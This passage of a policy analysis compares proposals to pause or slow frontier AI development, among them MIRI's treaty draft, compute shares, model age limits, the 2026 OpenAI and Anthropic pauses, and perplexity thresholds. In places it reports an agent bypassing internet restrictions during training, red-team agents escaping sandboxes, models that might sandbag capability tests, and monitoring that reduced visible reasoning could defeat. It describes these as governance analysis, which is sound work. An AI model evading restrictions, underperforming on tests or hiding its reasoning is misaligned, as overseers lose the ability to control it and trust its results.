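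The Research Controls division would also interpret and revise the definitions, and researchers could ask it to clarify or move a boundary. In an emergency, the Technical Body's Director-General could move a boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council acts only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block approval. This veto protects researchers from hasty restrictions, but if methods improved suddenly and one of the two governments preferred the looser rule, that rule would return within a month. The draft is also slightly inconsistent about the ordinary procedure. Article VIII lets the Technical Body revise the definitions of restricted research under the process in Article III, but Article VIII is not on Article III's list of provisions open to routine technical changes.

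### A chain of 10% gains under Article VIII

Suppose the engineers who found the 10% method ask the Research Controls division whether they may develop it. Their lawyer argues that a 10% saving isn't dramatic and does not materially advance anyone towards superintelligence, and on an ordinary reading of the words the lawyer is right. A month later another team makes the same argument about another 10%. If the gains don't overlap, 44 such methods reduce the compute needed to less than 1% of the original amount (0.9^44 ≈ 0.0097). A capability that once required 10^24 FLOP is then available below the monitored band, although no single project made a dramatic advance.

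The team clearly doesn't intend this, since its notes say the prohibition would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". On that reading, the first 10% is already illegal, and so is much of the field's ordinary engineering. The text and the notes therefore contradict each other on the most common kind of progress. Negotiators could fix the text by requiring that the combined effect of all projects of a type be significant, rather than the effect of each project alone. They would then have to accept that the rule covers a great deal of minor work.

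In the team's two 2026 papers, Scher analyses how governments could verify a research ban but takes no position on what it should cover, and Barnett also leaves the exact scope open. The team answers the charge of vagueness by proposing that an expert body make the everyday decisions, much as an American agency now decides what counts as a nuclear secret. That could work for a field with a modest number of borderline projects, but AI research has an enormous number. The expert body would have had to rule on every record in the NanoGPT contest, for example.

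The approved list of techniques in Article IV is a better answer. An inspector examining a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would only have to check whether each method is on the list, not judge whether a 10% saving is significant. Developers may not use unlisted methods in such a run, so a long series of small gains from them would be as illegal as one large gain. Inspectors would also treat an unfamiliar method as evidence that somebody had been doing restricted research.

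The list does not apply below 10^22 FLOP, where anyone may train a model without oversight. Sixteen H100s can run for almost a week before reaching that threshold, which is enough to find many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. Researchers willing to break the law could develop the whole chain of 44 methods on unmonitored chips and keep the results. They couldn't use the methods in a declared run, but a government that left the treaty could use them all at once. In that case, the list would have prevented open use of the methods but not the buildup of an overhang.

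### The power it gives to governments

To enforce the treaty, governments would register chips, inspect training code, interview researchers and track where they work. Penalties would have to be heavy enough to deter, and the team suggests in a footnote that states might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity. As a last resort, the treaty allows a country to sabotage or bomb another's data centres. Researchers could ask the Research Controls division for a ruling, but only governments could use the treaty's dispute procedure.

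Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse some of these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous to freedom. If a private company built an ASI that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also propose safeguards, including narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control.

Their reply will convince those who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Someone who thinks it is distant or impossible will expect no such concentration of power and see only harm in the surveillance. The team also compares the halt with an unrestrained race, and a reader might prefer something in between, such as audits of the few companies that can train frontier models. The team would respond that audits don't stop anyone, so the disagreement again depends on whether developers can make advanced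 AI safe while they build it.

Shared control would make it hard for one government to tighten the rules for its own purposes, but it would protect people less well against a measure that suits both governments. One of the two countries also has no independent courts where a researcher could appeal.

### Capability from post-training and inference

A FLOP limit on training makes sense if training compute roughly determines what a model can do. The team would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before a model exists, so it settles for compute as the best available proxy. That proxy has become weaker because developers now gain a good deal of capability from post-training and from letting a model reason for longer when it runs.

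The draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP partly addresses this. For a model originally trained with 10^26 FLOP, it allows a run 0.1% as large. Since post-training has usually needed much less compute than pre-training, even a run that small might produce a noticeable improvement. The draft also sets its limits per run and doesn't say whether successive runs on the same model count together. Inspectors would see a series of runs above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse approval, but a developer who kept every run just below that threshold wouldn't need approval.

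The treaty leaves a larger gap at inference, because it lets people run existing models without a FLOP limit and its definition of training methods excludes techniques that don't change the model, such as better prompts. The notes to Article VIII say that the research ban should extend to advances in inference, and the Technical Body would test whether new techniques had made old models more capable. If so, it could lower the training limits, but this wouldn't affect models people already had.

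When the team drafted the treaty, it judged that just running the models of August 2025 could not contribute much to building an ASI. It warned that governments would have to monitor inference as well as training once a model could automate AI research. By the summer of 2026, such automation was under way. Permission to run existing models freely makes the treaty affordable for the rest of the economy, but it is now the treaty's most outdated provision.

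Barnett explains that inference would be much harder to monitor than training because a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Anyone can copy the model, and no one knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. He puts the size of the top open models at about one terabyte. The treaty allows an unmonitored cluster 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size would fit on chips that inspectors never see. If that model could do AI research, a ban aimed at human researchers would lose much of its effect. He therefore argues that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, and should start now by tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them.

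Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a halt that takes more account of inference. He would put hard caps on the compute used to run AI systems as well as to train them, enforced partly by security features built into the chips. He would also hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and exempt weaker or more specialised systems. A cap on inference compute would limit how fast a single large system could work. It would do less to restrict a capable model running on a handful of older chips without those security features, which is the case that worries Barnett.

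Capping FLOP is therefore a reasonable way to stop developers from training the next, larger model, but it does a poor job of containing a model that already exists. MIRI's team can reasonably answer the objection only if the halt starts early enough, and by its own reasoning, the models of late 2026 may already be close to the point where training limits are no longer enough.

### How the halt would end

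The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, experts agreed that the methods would work for an ASI, and strong controls against misuse were in place. Development would then continue cautiously in a single, globally monitored project.

Finke writes that a panel of experts could judge whether the danger had passed, but governments might weigh the risks differently from the panel. He expects that companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the wording of any condition for relaxing the restrictions without removing the danger. Groups that wanted to keep the restrictions could work just as hard to prevent a finding that AI had become safe. He recommends a fixed-term agreement, with governments creating a new organisation at the start to work out the conditions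 for relaxing it.

Finke also recommends letting a country withdraw after four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He reasons that an outside state could build a frontier-scale data centre in about that time. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, and the departing country must first surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Finke's version would be easier for a government to sign, but it would let a country that had quietly collected better methods leave with its chips intact.

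## The case for slowing the rate of research inside companies

MIRI's halt would need an expert body to decide which research is illegal. In its August 2026 proposals, the AI Futures Project tries to avoid most of those decisions by limiting the resources that research uses. Engineers need chips to test ideas and increasingly rely on AI systems to write and run the experiments. A company with less of either will find and confirm fewer advances, whether a single large one like the transformer or 44 methods that each save 10%.

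The group also thinks a limit on compute is harder to abuse than a limit on risk. A compute limit applies equally to every frontier company, so a government can't easily use it to punish a company it dislikes. A company could still bribe officials to ignore misused chips, but bribery would be easier to prove than bias in an assessor's judgement.

Amodei also wants slower development rather than a halt. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He expects rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices, especially when it leads the field, though he concedes that staying ahead also speeds up everyone else. The blogger TheZvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that those practices are still woefully inadequate, so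 spreading them is a weak reason to join the race.

### A stopgap with every chip serving customers

The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a temporary pause during which companies may use their compute only to run inference for outside customers, leaving any spare chips idle. Companies keep their income but can't train frontier models, and an auditor only has to check that the customers are real. Engineers could work out the 10% method on paper, but they couldn't test it on their company's chips.

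The group admits two gaps. A company that sees the pause coming could generate training data and save it for later. Its engineers could also keep reducing the compute needed for inference during the pause. If they halved it, the company could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips once the pause ended.

The stopgap would also halt safety experiments that need the company's chips. The group would like to allow them, but auditors would then have to tell safety research from capabilities research, which is the problem the stopgap avoids. It therefore sees the measure as a way to gain time until a government can allow training again under better rules. If dangerous capabilities seem far enough away, it would skip the stopgap.

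The group says the US government could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog disputes the legal basis, arguing that no existing statute mentions compute shares or frontier training. The government would therefore probably have to rely on the Defense Production Act or on emergency economic powers, which the Supreme Court has recently read narrowly, according to the reader. This is anonymous legal opinion, but the proposal does say little about which law would authorise an order.

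### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The next option sets minimums of 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, and lets training resume on the remaining 5%. The customer minimum alone would slow development. The AI Futures Project adds the safety minimum because some safety research needs a lot of compute, and so does monitoring models while they run.

The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise it towards 25% once the arrangement produced safety results without much capabilities progress. A company could also meet the requirement by giving compute to outside safety nonprofits.

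Since these shares only indirectly control what models can do, the group wants the government to measure capability as well and adjust the shares if progress is too fast. Companies would then have a reason to make their models look weak, and might train them to do badly on tests of AI R&D. The group thinks auditors could catch this by training the model further on AI R&D tasks to bring out its real ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of deception.

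The group also modelled the effect of the shares, using the assumptions of two of its forecasters. In the model, the minimums begin when companies reach Automated Coder, meaning AI has fully automated software engineering. The group assumes that safety research will advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so capabilities work effectively gets 10%. The same calculation therefore applies to a rule whose only requirement is that companies use 90% of their compute for customers.

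The results partly count against the proposal. A fixed compute share gains most of its extra time while capabilities are relatively low, but the group most wants a slowdown later, when the danger is greater and AI systems could contribute more to safety research. The group concludes that a well-run limit on risk would work better, though it thinks such a limit would be harder to prepare and easier for companies and governments to manipulate. These results come from a forecasting model, and nobody has yet tried compute shares at a real company.

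### The room that 5% leaves

If a company has chips equal to 1 million H100s, its 5% for capabilities is 50,000 chips. At about 10^15 operations per second per chip, the rate used earlier for the cluster of sixteen, they perform 5 × 10^19 operations per second, or roughly 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year.

This is a large amount of compute by the standards of existing laws and proposals. The 50,000 chips would reach MIRI's proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours, the European Union's threshold of 10^25 in a little over two days, and California's 10^26 in about 23 days. The largest training run would have to be smaller than the yearly total, because the 5% also has to cover experiments and running AI researchers. The company would still have far more compute than it needed to look for small improvements. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue were possible on the equivalent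 of eight H100s, and 50,000 chips could run 6,250 experiments of that size at once.

A research limit set as a percentage of the company's compute also rises as the company adds chips. If the company doubled its chips, the same 5% would allow 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year. Serving customers, which the rule protects, is the company's main source of income and would help pay for those chips.

A fixed share therefore cuts research compute sharply once and then lets it grow again. Suppose the company had been using half its compute for capabilities research, and the rule cut that tenfold, to 5%. If the fleet doubled every year, research compute would return to its old level after 3.3 years. If methods also improved 3x a year, the company could do as much research as before after only 1.3 years. That is probably too short, because engineers with less compute would improve their methods more slowly,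 so the true figure would lie between 1.3 and 3.3 years.

If the fleet doubled, a regulator would have to halve the share from 5% to 2.5% to hold research compute steady. It could instead set a fixed number of chips, which would not grow with the fleet, but a ceiling of 50,000 chips would not restrain a company that owned only 50,000. A 5% share would limit that company to 2,500 chips, while leaving its larger rival with twenty times as many.

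### An age limit on the models that do research

The AI Futures Project would let a government use the nine-month age limit on models for AI R&D, rather than compute shares, perhaps together with a minimum for safety research. Nine months is the group's best guess.

While AI systems contribute little to research, the age limit barely affects engineers, who lose little by using an older system. Once AI systems do most of the research, the limit keeps the strongest models from helping to build their successors. The group's model therefore projects faster progress than under the compute shares at low capability levels, and slower progress at high ones. The age limit may also appeal to people who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself, because they would expect it to hold companies back very little.

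The group also argues that the limit would postpone the moment when a model can sabotage research or train its successor to pursue the model's own aims. It adds that the public would probably use a model before the company's own AI researchers did, which would give society more time to respond.

Auditors would have to decide whether a model's activity counts as AI R&D, which the group thinks they could learn to do. Fixing the billing system clearly doesn't count and fixing the training code does, but a model might also speed up software that both of them use. If safety research were exempt, auditors would also have to judge the purpose of the work. The government could avoid this by limiting AI-assisted safety work to a share of compute and having companies publish the results from it.

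An age limit also doesn't restrict how much computing power a company uses. A company could run ten times as many copies of an old model, or use all its chips to train a much larger new one. Auditors would also need records of how engineers did each piece of work, because the 10% method looks the same whichever model helped to find it.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic tried limits of their own in 2026, although a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes. Their main measures differed in what they stopped:

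| Measure | What stopped | What continued | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers | Until 1 October |
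| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next flagship model | Smaller-scale research and existing products | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Capabilities research with a new frontier model | Safety, alignment and security work with that model | 14 days after training |

OpenAI's August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. The two-week pause covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It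 kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

Much of the work on better methods could go on under these terms. Altman described the pause as covering "some frontier RL training" in a post that The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reprints. The description doesn't mention pre-training, so engineers could presumably have continued to test the 10% method on small models. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, adds that Altman still expected to release new models soon, and that the pause would affect later ones.

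After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, Help Net Security reports. An AI system that can't run code can't do much engineering, so this probably restricted automated AI R&D more directly than the two-week pause did. OpenAI later restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. Safety and alignment work moved to the secured systems first, while much of the work on Astra was still waiting in mid-August. The new monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed for the inference it covers, which leaves less for research unless the company buys more chips.

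The September pause was broader, but its wording was unclear. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, all training of those models stopped. If it applies to all three activities, training without tools, including pre-training, could continue. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said which other models the pause covered, how long it would last, or whether it applied only to tools with internet access.

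Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the public service for developers ran normally because the pause applied only to internal development. OpenAI said it would end the pause after confirming that the gap was closed and testing its systems further. It would not resume training the model involved, but planned a new training run with more work on alignment.

OpenAI ended its pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference, as it announced three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* uses the company's count of 11 days, which seems to run from 20 September, the day of the incident. The wider pause began later, and OpenAI announced it on 25 September, so it lasted between six and eleven days. The October announcement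 mentions only reinforcement learning and internal inference, which suggests that pre-training may never have stopped.

OpenAI did find real faults during the pause. It set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems, and they discovered unknown weaknesses that let them escape closed environments and reach the internet. OpenAI then resumed training with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position, as Business Standard reports. At a rate of 3x a year, stopping all algorithmic progress for 11 days would have forgone a gain of only about 3%, although the company could have lost much more than that from idle chips and delayed training runs.

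### What Anthropic postponed

Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next flagship model from November to January. OpenAI's pauses may not have covered pre-training. Amodei announced the delay in his essay of 30 November. According to UA.News, he attributes it to a need for better security and alignment, not to an incident, and will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January.

Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were following them. These moves may slow the company more than the new date does. A training run that starts six weeks late can still benefit from everything engineers learn in the meantime, but engineers who work on security aren't looking for better methods.

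Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay. At 3x a year, methods improve by about 13% in six weeks. If small experiments still produced that gain, the January run would get 13% more out of the same compute than a November run would have. For instance, if the engineers found the 10% method in December, they could use it in January. The amount of capability lost also depends on how the company uses the chips set aside for pre-training until then. If it uses them to serve customers, research gets no more compute than before, but if it uses them to run experiments, the delay may give researchers more room to find improvements.

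Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that in October Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", listing it among the risks to investors in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. According to the newsletter, Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk, but only the company knows the original date. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

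Each of these pauses stopped large or risky runs but let most of the search for small improvements continue. That makes sense if the aim is to secure a particular model or data centre, as both companies said it was. It would slow the general pace of research only if progress depends mainly on large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues believe.

### Fourteen days compared with nine months

Of these measures, Anthropic's waiting period comes closest to the AI Futures Project's age limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. UA.News reports that Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction, and says the company may lengthen it over time. Business Standard stresses that the wait is an experiment inside one company. Amodei also wants a law that would make every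 frontier company wait about 60 to 90 days.

Both waits delay when a new model can help build the next one. Suppose a company finishes a new model on the first day of every quarter. With no rule, the July model can help with the October model from the start. With a 14-day wait, it can help from 15 July, so engineers lose its assistance for two weeks out of thirteen and use the April model in the meantime. With a nine-month limit, the newest model they can use from July through September is the previous October's.

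At a rate of 3x a year, methods improve by about 4% in 14 days and by a factor of 2.3 in nine months. A 14-day wait therefore has little effect at the current pace. It would matter more if AI systems became able to build their successors in days. If every model had to wait before helping to build the next, a 14-day rule would allow at most 26 generations a year. A 90-day rule would allow four a year, and a nine-month rule would allow four in three years.

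This supports Amodei's comparison with control rods, since even a short wait prevents the fastest kind of runaway. But a two-week delay would still allow 26 generations a year, far too many for people to study each model properly before it helped to produce another. Business Standard also reports that METR found Anthropic's systems improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR attributed this partly to AI assistance in development. If that is right, AI assistance is already speeding up research, and a delay of any length would reduce that effect, but a two-week delay would reduce it only slightly.

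The length of the wait also determines who uses a model first. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. With a 14-day wait, the company's researchers could have used Mythos for capabilities work more than three months before its release, while with a nine-month wait, the public would have had it first. The longer wait would give outsiders time to examine a model before it speeds up research, but a 14-day wait would do so only if the company released the model almost immediately.

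The two waits differ mainly in length, by enough to change what they achieve, but they also treat exemptions differently. Anthropic lets its staff use the new model immediately for alignment, safety and security, so somebody must decide what each piece of work is for, and Tech Trenches objects that the company makes that decision itself. A safety team could legitimately use the model on the third day to find faults in the training code, and the repaired code would also make the next model cheaper to train. The AI Futures Project's limit can apply to all AI R&D, whatever its purpose, but this would keep the best models from safety researchers for nine months.

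## The case for tests that must be passed before development continues

Compute shares and age limits hold back every frontier company, even one whose models are harmless. A conditional rule would let work continue until a test or an assessment gave a reason to stop. The rule could set a capability threshold, which is a level of measured ability such as a score on hacking tasks, or a risk threshold, which is a limit on the estimated probability of harm. Under either threshold, engineers could develop the 10% method freely, and a regulator would step in only if the method helped produce a model that crossed it.

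### Coordinated pausing and the company policies

An early and detailed version came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps in September 2023:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
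3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once developers reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme has four versions, which differ in what makes a developer take part. In the first and loosest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure enforces it. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause. In the third, they share one auditor and all pause if any model fails. In the fourth, a law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett expect antitrust law to be a particular obstacle, and suggest that sending the notices through a third party might help.

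During the pause, developers would also withhold models similar to the one that failed, restrict access to any already in use, and publish no related research. Alaga and Schuett are less certain that developers should stop the research itself. They leave open how dangerous a result has to be, which models count as similar, and which research counts as related. If the failed model used the 10% method, its developer would probably have to keep the method secret but might continue refining it. The paper also cites advice that developers plan other uses for the idle chips, which could include experiments on better methods.

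Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The experts may agree less than this figure suggests, because people can accept that statement while disagreeing about which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous.

Anthropic made a similar promise on its own in 2023, when its first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to strengthen safeguards as its models became more capable and to pause if the safeguards fell behind. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company can still choose to stop, as it did when it postponed a training run in November, but it is no longer committed to stopping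 after a worrying test result if rivals are close behind.

GovAI's scheme avoids this difficulty in theory, because one failed test stops every participant at once. But its voluntary versions can't bind a company that stays out, and by late 2026 the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for common rules.

### Amodei's five principles for a federal law

Earlier in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that outside testers examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated R&D that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release. Amodei's 30 November outline would also cover models that never leave the company. The reason, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*, is that an internal model can go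 wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one.

The first of the five principles is that companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists alignment, monitoring and security as the subjects of these assessments. Companies would also disclose serious incidents.

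The second principle is testing and auditing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Parekh reports that Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Under the third principle, embedded evaluators would check that safety practices work as companies describe them.

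The fourth is the 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports.

The fifth principle directly addresses the pace of development. In September Amodei had suggested either limiting the compute that companies spend on capabilities or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without safety and security to match. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a compute limit only slows the company down. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Diario TI names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, as a candidate and notes that the essay doesn't propose values for them.

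Parekh reads the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even without imminent danger. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small firm could develop the 10% method and sell it to all of them. States could set stricter rules, and a company that complied could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

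TheZvi supports the risk assessments but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually follows. He has a similar worry about testing. The leading companies already test their models and let outsiders test them, but this changes little if a bad result has no consequences. The power to block a training run would add consequences, but an agency can use that power consistently only after somebody has chosen the thresholds.

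### OpenAI's limit relative to people

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles for shared standards. Developers should accept limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they should pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

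The first principle would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, on the grounds that people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grew and people became more capable. Amodei's fifth principle, by contrast, would let a company with good enough safeguards continue to any level. In his post on X, which NDTV Profit reprints, Altman expects monitoring and alignment to constrain progress in the near term. Society would then have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

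OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing), because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Parekh points out that OpenAI does not mention a government role or enforcement. A company that doubted its rivals would therefore have the same reason to keep going that Anthropic had in February.

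### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI comes mostly from training a very large predictor on a great deal of data, and that other techniques then bring out what the predictor can do. If that is right, the quality of the predictions should track the source of new abilities.

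Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text. Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability given to the correct token. Here it is (ln 64)/4 ≈ 1.04. Perplexity is e^1.04 ≈ 2.83, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among 2.83 equally likely options. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

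According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of company code that it had kept out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the score fell. The middle columns below convert the scores, assuming natural logarithms:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities |
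|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | 45% or more | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% | Unknown |

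This measure suits gradual progress because better data, better methods and more chips all lower perplexity. The 10% method would count no matter who found it or how small it looked. For this reason, Tenobrus, a METR employee, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, in a personal opinion quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Developers also track prediction error throughout a training run, so a company could stop a run on the day it reached the limit. With most tests of ability, it would have to finish the model first.

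Pachocki concedes four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, which Mint's *Explained* quotes in full. Companies use different test data and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect gains made after pre-training, above all those from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because all text is partly unpredictable.

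Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes comparison harder. In the example above, the first model gave the whole line a probability of 1/64. If a rival's model split the same line into three longer tokens and also gave it 1/64, the rival's perplexity would be 4 instead of 2.83, although both models predicted the line equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but not the effect of different test data. thezvi relays a concern that OpenAI's own curve may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

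The lowest possible log-perplexity is unknown, and this matters more as models improve. If it were 0.60, a step from 0.99 to 0.91 would close about a fifth of the remaining gap, while a smaller step from 0.70 to 0.65 would close half of it. A regulator watching the raw score could think progress was slowing just as it became more consequential. Pachocki expects smaller gains near the minimum to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

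In practice, the most serious problem with perplexity is that it misses progress made after pre-training. thezvi observes that OpenAI's perplexity score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measures the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. That length rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. A rule based on perplexity alone would have registered almost no progress over those years.

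No one could have known where to set a limit, either. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki thinks it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for over a year before the model that scored about 0.76 began to answer long-standing ones in quick succession. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't propose a first limit or a date.

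There is still a good reason to link perplexity to monitoring. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with better perplexity scores can do more work without writing out their reasoning. People who monitor that reasoning would then see less of what a model is doing. Pachocki wants developers to stay behind a limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to this kind of monitoring. If draganover is right, his limit would hold back the improvement that makes the current method fail. draganover adds that Anthropic has also published perplexity scores, so researchers can start to work out how to compare them.

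### Ten small steps under one threshold

Suppose a rule requires a review when a model gains 5 points on a capability index, and a company makes ten models in a year, each 1.5 points above the last. The total gain is 15 points, close to the 14 a year that Epoch AI reported in September 2026 for the best models on its Capabilities Index. If the rule compares each model with the previous one, no review takes place, because each gain is only 1.5 points. If it instead compares each model with the last one reviewed, the fourth model triggers a review at 6 points and the eighth triggers another.

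Amodei's waiting period needs the same clause. It would apply to a model that is much more capable, and a law would have to add "than the last model that went through the wait". Otherwise a company could reach its next system through a series of slightly better models, none of which had to wait. The law would also have to define a model, because reinforcement learning can improve the same system for months, and a company could call every version one model. Testing saved versions at intervals during training would close that loophole.

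Older company policies dealt with small steps fairly well. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months. Effective compute adjusts the FLOP total for better methods, so the 10% method raises it by about 11%. If the gains didn't overlap, the fourteenth such method would trigger a test even if the company never used more chips. A 2024 revision called for a new full assessment once a model had a fourfold rise in effective compute over the last fully assessed model, or six months' worth of improvements in post-training and similar techniques.

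A trigger based on time catches improvements that an index or a compute estimate misses, such as better tools for a model. But it allows more change between tests when progress speeds up. With ten models spread evenly over the year, a six-month rule tests the fifth and the tenth, each after a gain of 7.5 points. If automated research raised the number of models to thirty, the index would rise 22.5 points between tests under the same rule, while the 5-point rule would require seven reviews in the year. The older policies sensibly used both kinds of trigger and required a test at whichever came first.

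A fixed ceiling, such as a log-perplexity of 0.70, needs no baseline because any chain of small steps eventually reaches it. An agency could use relative gains to decide when to test and a fixed ceiling to decide when to stop.

### Safety cases and a monthly risk ceiling

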